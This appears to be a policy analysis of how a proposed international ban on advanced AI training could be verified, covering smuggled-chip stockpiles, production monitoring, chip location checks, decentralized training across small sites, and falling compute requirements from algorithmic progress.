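Untracked chips could come from stock that companies bought before the agreement, from diverted new production, or from factories that inspectors don't monitor. These sources need largely different remedies, and the smuggling estimates cover only part of the old stock, but critics tend to treat all three as one problem.

Most existing AI chips are easy to find. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their data centres can be located without espionage. Scher and colleagues propose that authorities start with the largest clusters and work down.

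| Time after the agreement starts | Clusters under monitoring |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 |
| Day 100 | Above 100 |
| Year 2 | All covered clusters (above 16) |

The last row fits badly with the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to find every covered cluster. Owners would have to report even small clusters within the first 100 days, but searching for unreported ones would take much longer. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether authorities could find a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100 chips.

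Sales records are the best tool for this search. The agreement would draw on several years of records from chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and from the companies that build servers. Smuggled chips appear in these records because their makers sold them to somebody before they disappeared. The records don't show where a chip is now, but they identify its last legal owner, who then has to explain where it went. The Megaspeed figures came from this kind of comparison.

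If inspectors did the same for every buyer, they could calculate roughly how many chips were missing instead of guessing from press reports. They would still have to distinguish hidden chips from those that owners had scrapped without a record. Today outsiders can't agree on how much computing power China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

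Owners of smuggled chips also have some reason to declare them. A company that bought them to run a chatbot could keep doing so in a monitored facility, and Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy the chips from owners who come forward or subsidise their electricity. Owners who fear punishment for buying the chips would also need some assurance.

The inspectors' job gets easier over time, because chips wear out and owners can't easily replace them on a monitored market. Scher and colleagues say an AI chip typically lasts only a few years. If a hidden stock of 660,000 lost a fifth of its working chips every year, about 216,000 would remain after five years and 71,000 after ten. The loss rate is invented and may be too high. Companies often retire chips because newer ones are cheaper to run, and a secret project under a ban has no newer ones to buy. It can run old chips until they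 fail, repair them, or keep some in storage. MIRI's researchers want the authorities to watch the repair trade for this reason.

### New chips that go astray

New chips are easier to track than old ones because inspectors can begin at the factory. Most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run. Two or three companies dominate production of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data.

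The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent for monitoring factory gates. It allowed 13 years of inspections at former missile plants, where inspectors at the gates could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Chips are much harder to monitor this way because they are small and nobody can tell from the outside what a chip can do. Scher and colleagues leave the monitoring methods to an annex that negotiators would still have to write.

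So many chips are produced that losing even a small fraction would be serious. In a September 2026 study of the Chinese chip maker Huawei, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. If 1% of that computing power went missing, the loss would be 230,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling into China through 2025. To keep the annual loss below 1,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors would have to account for all but one part in 23,000.

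The draft allows a production cap that would shrink this problem while still covering replacements and a modest expansion. If production were capped at a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output, the same 1% leak would yield 23,000 H100-equivalents. If monitoring proved impossible, Scher and colleagues would consider banning the production of any new AI chips. Inspectors would then only have to check that factories were closed or making something else, but the world would lose all the permitted uses of the new chips.

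### Factories in China

The argument from a concentrated supply chain is weaker for China, which makes its own AI chips. Huawei produced about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million. Ascend chips are much slower than Nvidia's current chips, so together they amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar result from more generous assumptions. Even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, the total computing power of its chips would fall from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's.

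These percentages matter for the competition between the two companies, but they can mislead a verifier. Huawei would add more computing power in a single year than Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. If someone hid 1% of Huawei's 2026 output, they would have about 8,800 H100-equivalents, enough to pass the Strict Threshold in about a day and a half.

Huawei has depended heavily on foreign parts. Its leading chip of 2025 used processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of those parts to run out in 2026. If Huawei then has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Outsiders can trace imported parts through their makers' records, but those records will cover a smaller share of Huawei's production as Chinese suppliers replace foreign ones.

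China's dependence on foreign lithography machines also limits its chipmaking less than it appears to. SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer, makes usable AI chips with older machines, even though it can't buy the most advanced ones and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese equivalents until after 2030.

Huawei's product plans also undermine one of MIRI's ways of recognising an AI chip. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with factories that make high-bandwidth memory, and they list a large amount of this memory as a distinguishing feature of AI chips. But half of Huawei's planned 2026 production, about 750,000 chips, probably uses slower, more common memory. Huawei designed that chip mainly to run finished AI systems rather than train them, but it would still count towards a cluster's total. Inspectors would have to look for other features that Scher and colleagues mention, such as circuits for multiplying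 matrices.

The agreement's rules on monitoring production would apply to Chinese factories too. But their delivery records would be less independent than a foreign factory's, because a government that wanted to cheat might control the plant, the records and the buyer.

### Why export controls are an imperfect comparison

Chip smuggling into China shows how well one country can keep goods out of another that wants them. The United States has to stop the chips before they arrive, because it has no police in China and selling restricted chips is legal there. CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. US enforcement is also short of money. The agency responsible for the controls has an annual enforcement budget of $55 million, while CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in just three reported cases.

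Under MIRI's agreement, the Chinese government would be looking for the chips. It could question sellers, search data centres, prosecute anyone who failed to report, and examine customs declarations, some of which evidently record servers that Malaysia's export figures leave out. These are ordinary police powers, but American export officers don't have them in China, so a Chinese search should find many more chips than the present controls have stopped. Nobody knows how many more, because no government has ever tried to find every AI chip on its territory.

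Cooperation would also reduce the incentive to smuggle. Chinese companies buy restricted chips because the ones they can buy legally are slower and scarcer. The agreement would by default allow chip sales between members, as long as the chips went to monitored facilities. A company that wanted chips for permitted work could then order them legally, so only buyers who wanted to avoid monitoring would still have a reason to use the black market.

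The reply fails when the government itself wants to keep chips hidden. Its police protect the chips they are supposed to find, and its customs service can supply false records. Scher and colleagues expect that even a classified programme will have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point, so foreign sales records would still show a shortfall. But a shortfall doesn't show who has the chips. A government with 50,000 of them in a secret facility could blame smugglers who operated before the agreement, and past smuggling would make this believable.

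China would have the same problem checking the United States. By Epoch AI's count, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If the world's stock at the end of 2025 was about 22 million H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI's figures imply, 1% of the American share would be about 160,000. If those were hidden, Chinese officials would have to find them in a country where chips move freely and most owners are private companies.

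### Chips that report where they are

A register would be much easier to maintain if chips had a software feature that verified their location, as CNAS proposed in 2025. Owners of exported chips would periodically prove that the chips were not in China, and American officials could make this a condition of the export licence under existing powers. If a chip stopped reporting, investigators would know which chip was missing and which exporter had handled it, though not where it had gone.

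The tracking technology was not ready when MIRI published its draft. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that existing chips lacked such software, although an update could add it using the chips' existing security features. A determined government could probably break those features. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes location checks after sale in its plan for pausing AI development, but acknowledges that not all of the plan's mechanisms are ready to deploy.

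Less secure versions might take only months to develop. Scher and colleagues expected that checks able to withstand a government trying to cheat secretly would take another two to five years of work, so they would be ready in late 2027 at the earliest. Manufacturers would then have to produce new chips with the feature, or engineers would have to retrofit old ones. Scher and colleagues hope a retrofit would take one or two years if inspectors already know where the chips are.

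Because of that condition, location checks can't find an unrecorded chip that somebody smuggled years ago and never updated. They would help most with new production, by keeping recorded chips from disappearing unnoticed. An agreement that began before the technology was ready would have to rely on moving chips into declared buildings, as MIRI's draft does.

### How many missing chips would matter

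The computing power of chips sold each quarter is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so chips missing today will become a tiny share of the total. But only their absolute number matters for a ban. 100,000 hidden H100s are 0.5% of a world stock of 20 million and 0.05% of a stock of 200 million, but they train a model equally fast in both cases.

If building superintelligence took 10^26 FLOP, a group left with fewer than 1,000 chips after a search would need more than three years to do it, which would give others that long to notice. With 10,000 chips, the group would need only about four months.

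To get from today's estimates to these levels, the authorities would have to find almost everything:

| Smuggled stock at the start (H100-equivalents) | Share to find so that 10,000 remain | Share to find so that 1,000 remain |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 96.6% | 99.7% |
| 660,000 | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| 1.6 million | 99.4% | 99.9% |

If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, even finding 90% of the smuggled chips would leave 66,000 H100-equivalents. A project that had all of them could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 18 days and one of 10^27 FLOP in about six months.

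The table assumes the worst case, in which one organisation collects every chip that the search misses. Smugglers have sold to many buyers, and a company with 50 unreported chips gets no closer to superintelligence when strangers have another 50. The missed chips would become dangerous only if someone bought them up, which would expose the buyer to informants and police stings, or if their owners trained a model together over the internet.

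## Training spread over many small sites

MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents depends on the assumption that each small set of chips works alone. Sixteen H100s need two years for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, but a hundred such sets working together would need less than three weeks, even if they wasted more than half their computing power, and each set would be too small to stand out. The objection is that if developers can train one model over ordinary internet connections, inspectors can no longer use a register of large clusters to tell who is training what.

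Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 404*, a March 2025 issue of his AI newsletter, that many AI policy tools might stop working once somebody trained a 70-billion-parameter model across about ten data centres. He added that nobody had done it yet. A year later, the company Covenant AI did almost exactly that, with outside contributors who supplied computing power in return for rewards.

### Why training usually happens in one building

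In each training step, the chips split a batch of data, and each computes how every parameter should change to reduce the model's error on its share. The chips then average these changes, called gradients, and apply the result, so they all start the next step with the same model. A gradient contains one number for each parameter, so it is about as large as the model.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 over a home connection, with an upload speed of 60 megabits a second, would take about 5,000 years. The model has 671 billion parameters, so a single exchange of gradients would take about eight days, and the training run needed about 235,000 steps.

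Data centres use special wiring to move data between chips quickly. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Pluralis Research, reports that chips in the same machine exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and separate machines exchange tens of gigabytes a second. A home connection is thousands of times slower. A round trip over it also takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds, compared with a few microseconds in a data centre. The largest models don't fit in one chip's memory, so several chips have to share each copy and pass intermediate results to one another within every training step.

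The chips also have to keep pace with one another, since each step must wait for the slowest chip. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, the run was interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Meta could replace the broken part and resume from a saved copy, which is much harder when the computers belong to hundreds of strangers who can switch them off at any time.

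MIRI's drafters relied on these difficulties. Their definition of a covered cluster includes chips in different places if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the drafters chose this figure because it is below the speed of the links between AI machines but above that of almost any internet connection outside a data centre.

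### Exchanging updates less often

Low-communication training lets each site work alone for many steps before it contacts the others. At Google DeepMind, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described the method that most later work builds on:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the others.
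3. Each site compares its copy with the one it started from and sends out the difference.
4. The sites average these differences, apply the result to the starting model, and begin the next round with the new version.

If θ is the shared model at the start of a round, θᵢ is the copy at site i after its local steps, and there are N sites, the simplest version of this rule makes the new shared model

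θ − α × (1/N) × Σ(θ − θᵢ)

where α controls how far the shared model moves. When α is 1, the new model is just the average of all the copies. DiLoCo also uses momentum, which carries part of the previous rounds' movement into the next one.

Sites that exchange updates every 500 steps instead of every step need about 500 times less bandwidth. Douillard and colleagues found that a model trained this way across eight sites performed as well as one trained with updates exchanged at every step.

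Later methods also shrink each message. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which sites sent only the largest changes, at very low precision, and saved the rest for later rounds. This made each message 146 times smaller. The sites trained for 20 minutes at a time and then took about 70 seconds to exchange updates, so they spent 94.5% of the time computing. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run with a much smaller model, sites trained for 38 minutes and communicated for 8.3 minutes in each round.

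The drawback of working alone is that the copies drift apart between exchanges. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, MIRI's Robi Rahman (2026) compares this to two copies descending parallel valleys. Each gets closer to the bottom, but the point halfway between them may be on top of the hill between the valleys.

Epoch AI calculates from later Google experiments that a training run on eight sites needs about 1.5 times as much computation as a run on one site to get the same result. If every further eightfold increase in sites multiplies the computation by 1.5 again, a run on N sites needs N^0.195 times as much as a run on one site, or about six times as much at 10,000 sites.

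Nobody has tested this rule at anything like 10,000 sites. Rahman's estimates draw on experiments with at most 16 sites and 16 billion parameters. The rule may be too pessimistic for large models, since Clark reported that Google's researchers found the penalty for adding sites shrank as models grew. It may also be too optimistic, because nobody has yet combined all the bandwidth-saving methods in one very large run, and some of them may not work well together.

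### Data centres, small clusters and home computers

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes runs that one organisation coordinates across several places from runs in which a community pools its computers. The size of the sites also matters for a ban, because a company that links five registered data centres is much easier to monitor than one that links five hundred rented rooms.

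AI companies already train models across several large data centres, partly because they can't get enough electricity in one place. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. MIRI's agreement would put all of these sites on the register. Inspectors would have to add up the computation across sites, but they wouldn't have to look for hidden buildings.

In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say the policy fears about decentralized training are overstated. The article argues that only around a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, even across several locations, and that anyone who split a frontier run into small sites would have to lay conspicuous fibre-optic cables between them. The argument about cables has become weaker. Lidin and colleagues report their communication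 times for connections of 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads, less than twice the speed of an average American connection.

A single organisation with many small, unregistered clusters is harder to deal with. No site uses enough power to stand out, and an inspector who comes across one might see only a legal set of 16 chips. MIRI's draft already forbids using such sets together, but MIRI acknowledges that having this rule doesn't mean it can be enforced.

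Community projects have to recruit in public, so inspectors could easily find out about them. Stopping them could be harder. Kryś and colleagues warn that a network without a central server has no obvious point where it could be shut down. No project had built such a network when they wrote in 2025, and the 2026 runs still have such points. Pluralis Research hosts a program that admits each new contributor to its network. Participants in Covenant AI's run exchanged updates through storage rented from Cloudflare, an American internet company that a court could order to stop providing it.

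Home computers also contribute much less to training than one might expect from their numbers. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a slower, supervised AI race, estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which reports the estimate, concludes that even the Chinese government couldn't secretly use that many devices. Plan A therefore leaves consumer devices alone for now. If their production seemed likely to double, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, the plan would cap production or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI.

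A stockpile of gaming chips is a more realistic worry than a network of phones. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* estimates that data-centre chips train large models about three times as fast as consumer ones. A large stockpile of consumer chips could still quickly reproduce GPT-4, though it couldn't keep up with the frontier. That may be tolerable for export controls, but it is a bigger problem for MIRI's ban, because GPT-4's training compute was about 21 times the Strict Threshold.

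### The largest runs so far

| Run | Date | Hardware | Training FLOP | Compared with the Strict Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | December 2024 | Up to 14 sites with eight H100s each | 6 × 10^22 | 6% |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | About 17 sites at a time, with at least eight B200s each | 4.8 × 10^23 | 48% |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer chips | About 3 × 10^22 | 3% |
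| Grok 4 (conventional training) | 2025 | Large data centre | About 5 × 10^26 | 500 times |

In May 2026 Rahman identified Covenant-72B as the largest published training run based on DiLoCo. It used about a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025. On standard tests it roughly matched Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text.

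0G Labs (2026) also claims the record. It announced that it had trained a model of 107 billion parameters in July 2025 and would now retrain it in public. The parameter count alone doesn't show which run was larger, because computation also depends on the amount of training data.

The legal thresholds are a more useful comparison for a verifier than Grok 4. Covenant-72B used 48 times the Monitored Threshold and would have crossed the Strict Threshold if it had run for about twice as long. However, each participant's machine had eight B200s, equivalent to about 18 H100s, so it would have been a covered cluster by itself and its owner would have had to declare it. The INTELLECT-1 machines were small enough to avoid this if counted as separate sites, but that run used only an eighth as much compute.

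Pluralis-8B came closest to the popular idea of strangers training a model on their home computers. Avraham and colleagues divided the model into seven stages, and each contributor's machine held only one. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but the network still ran at 63% of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster. At that speed, it would have needed about four years to reach the Strict Threshold and about 2,000 years to match Grok 4.

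According to Epoch AI, the computation used in training runs over the internet grew about 600,000-fold from 2020 to the end of 2025, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs grew about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, runs over the internet would catch up in about five and a half years. At 20-fold a year, the record would have passed the Strict Threshold about three months after Covenant-72B, but Pluralis-8B, which came out four months later, was far smaller.

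Epoch AI doubts that projects training across many small sites can gather enough chips to catch up this decade. It estimates how far they could grow by looking at two older networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, had enough raw speed at its peak for a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Its computers did a very different kind of work, so the figure is generous. The computers that maintain Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, which would buy an AI data centre able to complete a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But Bitcoin pays its contributors, and a project that paid thousands of people for illegal work would have trouble keeping it secret.

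### How many sites a forbidden run would need

Epoch AI's rule gives a rough estimate of how many sites at MIRI's limit would be needed to complete 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. Sixteen H100s, under the earlier assumption of 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, complete about 1.37 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, so about seven sites would be enough if splitting the training between them caused no loss of efficiency. Under Epoch's rule, splitting it across twelve sites reduces their combined output by a factor of 12^0.195, or about 1.6, to that of 7.4 sites, so about twelve would be needed.

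A training run the size of Grok 4's (5 × 10^26 FLOP) would take about 3,650 sites if no work were lost. With losses, it would take about 27,000, because the rule implies that this many sites would waste six-sevenths of their work.

| Computation to match in 100 days | Sites of 16 H100s | Chips | Sites at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 12 | 190 | 37 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 210 | 3,300 | 640 |
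| 10^26 FLOP | 3,600 | 58,000 | 11,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 27,000 | 430,000 | 83,000 |

The last column shows how sensitive the estimate is to chip speed. Slower chips require more sites, which increases the losses, so if each site is 2.5 times slower, the network must be about three times larger. The lower rows also apply the rule far beyond anything researchers have tried.

In either case, breaking the law is far easier than training a frontier model. A run the size of Grok 4's is 500 times larger than one at the Strict Threshold, but it needs more than 2,000 times as many sites. A rich individual could set up a dozen sites with 190 chips in total. For a run the size of Grok 4's, one organisation would have to collect 430,000 chips, about two-thirds of Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

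A run just above the Strict Threshold is also of little use early in the ban, when better models are free to download. Such a run becomes more dangerous if better methods produce more capable models from 10^24 FLOP, which is one reason MIRI's draft also bans research into low-communication training.

Further training of existing models is a more immediate weakness. A single undeclared set of 16 H100s can exceed the limit on it, and several sets could go well beyond that. Reinforcement learning is also easier to spread across sites than the long initial training run, because much of the work is generating attempts at problems, which machines can do separately with a slightly outdated copy of the model.

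In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, this way. Kryś and colleagues point to tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. It is unclear whether the spread-out training was to blame, since the same tests raised doubts about reinforcement learning in general.

### The gap MIRI found in its own draft

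Rahman built a computer model of training over slow connections to test the agreement his colleagues had drafted. He assumed that every site stayed within the limit of 16 H100-equivalents and had a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection, and that authorities were actively looking for the operation. He compared the results with the limits in MIRI's draft, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53.

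He also let the developer train for about two years, much longer than companies do now. A very long run usually makes no sense, because a rival who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will finish first. The longest sensible run lasts

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the continuous yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At today's rates T is about 4.5 months. Rahman assumes that under MIRI's agreement hardware would improve by 6% a year, software by 50% and spending by 3%, which makes T about two years. A successful ban therefore has the awkward effect of making slow, patient cheating more worthwhile.

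| Size of the run | Cheapest hardware | Conventional, efficient run that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's Strict Threshold) | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4) | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP (SB 53) | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

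The sizes in the left-hand column allow for what the sites lose by working apart. The right-hand column also allows for the sites' limited memory, which forces the developer to use a smaller model and train it on far more data than would be efficient. From the first row to the last, the cost rises about 2,400-fold, while the model improves only as much as it would from 16 times more conventional computation.

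Rahman concludes that training over many sites can exceed every existing or proposed threshold using unregistered hardware, and can produce models as capable as the current frontier. His figures support the first claim much better than the second. By his own measure of quality, the $3.8 billion run is equivalent to using about as much computation as went into GPT-4, and companies had trained much larger models by 2025. He thinks the measure underrates moderately overtrained models, which developers often prefer because they are cheaper to run, but the runs at the top of his table are heavily overtrained.

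The calculations could overstate or understate what a developer could achieve. They extrapolate to as many as 250 times the number of sites in the experiments they draw on, and they assume that the developer has tens of trillions of words or word fragments of good training data. But Covenant-72B did better than the model had predicted, and methods are still improving. Shortening the run from two years to six months would make the result worse, but according to Rahman the developer would still be well above the thresholds.

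### A memory limit and other countermeasures

The gap arose partly because MIRI's definition measured clusters only by speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a set of them could stay below the limit and still hold a much larger model than 16 H100s can. In April 2026 MIRI changed its definition to cover any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory. The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, since each H100 has 80.

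Rahman estimates that the change would reduce the largest model an unregistered site can hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A cheater would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. The paper estimates the extra cost at roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP, whereas MIRI's earlier summary says the change nearly doubles the cost of frontier-scale models.

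A developer who can afford $31 million can probably afford 50% more, so the amendment's main benefit is that inspectors or informants would have more sites to discover. It would not affect the cheapest violation, a run of 10^24 FLOP, which would cost as much as before because sixteen H100s are exactly at both limits.

Rahman also rates the other options by how well they would work against private groups and against states:

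| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
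| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

Chip tracking works well because spreading a training run over many sites wastes computation. At 10^25 FLOP, the hardware costs about three times as much as at a single site, so a cheater has to divert more chips from legal owners. Kryś and colleagues also argue that low-communication methods change how developers can use computing power but don't reduce how much they need. But most chips don't yet support location checks, and sites can mix different kinds of hardware, so old untracked chips would remain useful to a cheater for years.

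Financial auditors could look for large purchases of chips, property and electrical equipment that have been split into small ones, much as banks already watch for customers who split payments to avoid reporting rules. Rahman expects auditors in a market economy to easily detect private spending on the scale of his Llama 3.1 example, $441 million, but he doesn't claim the same for $1.6 million.

Whistleblowers become more likely as the number of sites grows, because more people have to install and repair machines. Rahman suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties that result from their reports. The US Senate has passed a bill that would apply the same idea to chip smuggling. MIRI's summary calls it highly unlikely that anyone could keep a training run secret if technicians had to visit tens of thousands of sites. That scenario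 describes a run at the 2025 frontier, but a run across a dozen sites needs only a few trusted people.

### What remains for private groups and for states

A risk of exposure that is negligible for a small network becomes serious for a large one. If each site had a one in a thousand chance of being exposed during a 100-day run, and finding one site led investigators to the others, a network of 12 sites would have about a 1% chance of discovery, one of 210 sites about 19%, and one of 3,600 sites about 97%. The one in a thousand figure is invented, and a careful organiser would try to keep one site from revealing the rest.

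The objection is therefore right that a private group could probably complete a run slightly above the Strict Threshold without anyone noticing, even with the memory limit. But the resulting model would be weaker than ones the group could have downloaded. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take billions of dollars and tens of thousands of chips, and would involve suppliers, landlords, banks and technicians, any of whom could report it. The objection shows that the legal threshold is hard to enforce against private groups, but not that they could secretly reach the frontier.

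This conclusion holds only while dangerous systems need far more than 10^24 FLOP. It is also weaker for groups that start from a powerful released model and only train it further.

States are harder to stop. A government can pay for the largest network in Rahman's table, tell its banks to ignore the purchases and imprison technicians who talk. Rahman rates no single measure above medium against states. He rates whistleblower programmes as low, because one country's programme can't easily reach insiders who work for a government abroad. A government could also use sites larger than 16 H100-equivalents if it could protect them from inspection. It would then need fewer sites and lose less efficiency by splitting the training between them.

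Training spread over many small sites would still need chips, and more of them than one hidden data centre would. Spreading them out makes satellite images and power records less useful, but it doesn't remove the chips from foreign manufacturers' sales records. Rahman thinks chip registers, inspections and ordinary intelligence work can together make such a network detectable again, although none would defeat a determined state alone. That judgement depends on how complete the count of chips is. If a government has already hidden 100,000 chips, training methods that need little communication between sites give it more choice about where to put them.

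## The falling amount of computing power that dangerous AI needs

The estimates for small sites all assume that the computing power needed for a dangerous system will stay the same. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. Critics can therefore accept that inspectors would find nearly every large cluster and still expect the ban to fail, because in a few years a cheater might not need one.

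### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that reduces the FLOP needed to reach a given capability. If a run of 10^24 FLOP reached a certain test score last year and a run a third of that size reaches it now, methods have become three times as efficient. A developer who still uses 10^24 FLOP now gets a model as good as one that would have taken 3 × 10^24 FLOP with last year's methods.

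An early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. According to the paper, efficiency may often improve faster before a capability first appears than afterwards. All the published rates describe things AI can already do. The rate for superintelligence can't be measured because nobody has built one.

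The standard figure for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. MIRI's drafters used this figure. It covers only pre-training, the long first stage of training, and leaves out later stages such as reinforcement learning.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer data. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single capability scale, and assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training computation F as follows:

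C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with more computation, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. They then calculated how fast b had risen among the best models. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). With Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, the factor is about six.

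The weak point is k, which is estimated from only twelve models in three generations of Meta's Llama family. The first generation alone would give a rate of five, the second four, and the third 20. After also allowing for statistical error, Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, takes a more direct approach. For each of several capability levels, Scher found the models that reached it with less computation than any earlier model, and fitted a line to those records over time. The computation needed fell 16-fold per year on the median line, and about 60-fold per year on a weighted average of the lines.

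| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (recalculated later) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | Mostly pre-training, best models |
| Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* | 10-fold (author's best guess) | 2 to 50 | All training |
| MIRI | 16-fold or 60-fold (Scher's overall view: 20-fold) | 2 to 200 | Catching up, 2023–2025 |

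### Why the estimates differ

The higher figures measure how quickly other developers can match a capability that someone has already reached. Catching up is easier than getting there first, because developers can train a new model on an existing model's answers, which is called distillation. In an early example described by Epoch AI, a small model called DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training computation. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models, while Scher deliberately included them.

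The newest models also use much more computation to answer each question. Their training looks more efficient partly because some of the computation has moved from training to inference. Developers may also have tuned recent models to the tests, which would exaggerate progress.

Scher's method is sensitive to individual models. At one capability level it implied a 30,000-fold fall per year, and at another only a twofold fall. In the comments on the full LessWrong post, a critic argued that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Scher removed both, which lowered the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method overstated progress. They disagreed less about the following year, for which Scher forecast a 20-fold fall and the critic a 13-fold fall.

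The catch-up rate is more relevant to a ban when a cheater wants to reproduce a powerful model that a company has built but not released. A cheater trying to build superintelligence has no finished system to learn from, so the slower rate at the frontier is more relevant.

Scher's forecast matters for inspectors because catching up with an existing model would take much less computing power. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Under the earlier assumptions about chip speed, 16 H100s would need more than seven years to do that much computation. If the requirement fell 20-fold, they would need about four and a half months, and the training run would be well below the Strict Threshold.

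### How quickly the limits wear out

If the computation needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, the time until it has fallen 100-fold is

ln(100) / ln(r)

A capability that now needs 10^24 FLOP, the size at which MIRI would forbid training, would then need only 10^22, in a run that nobody has to report. The last column uses a similar calculation to show when a dangerous project would fit into an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s. It assumes that a dangerous system takes 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, which would require about 11,700 H100s to finish in 100 days.

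| Yearly fall in computation needed | Years until 10^24 FLOP becomes 10^22 | Years until 16 H100s can replace 11,700 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 | 16.3 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| 16-fold | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 1.6 |

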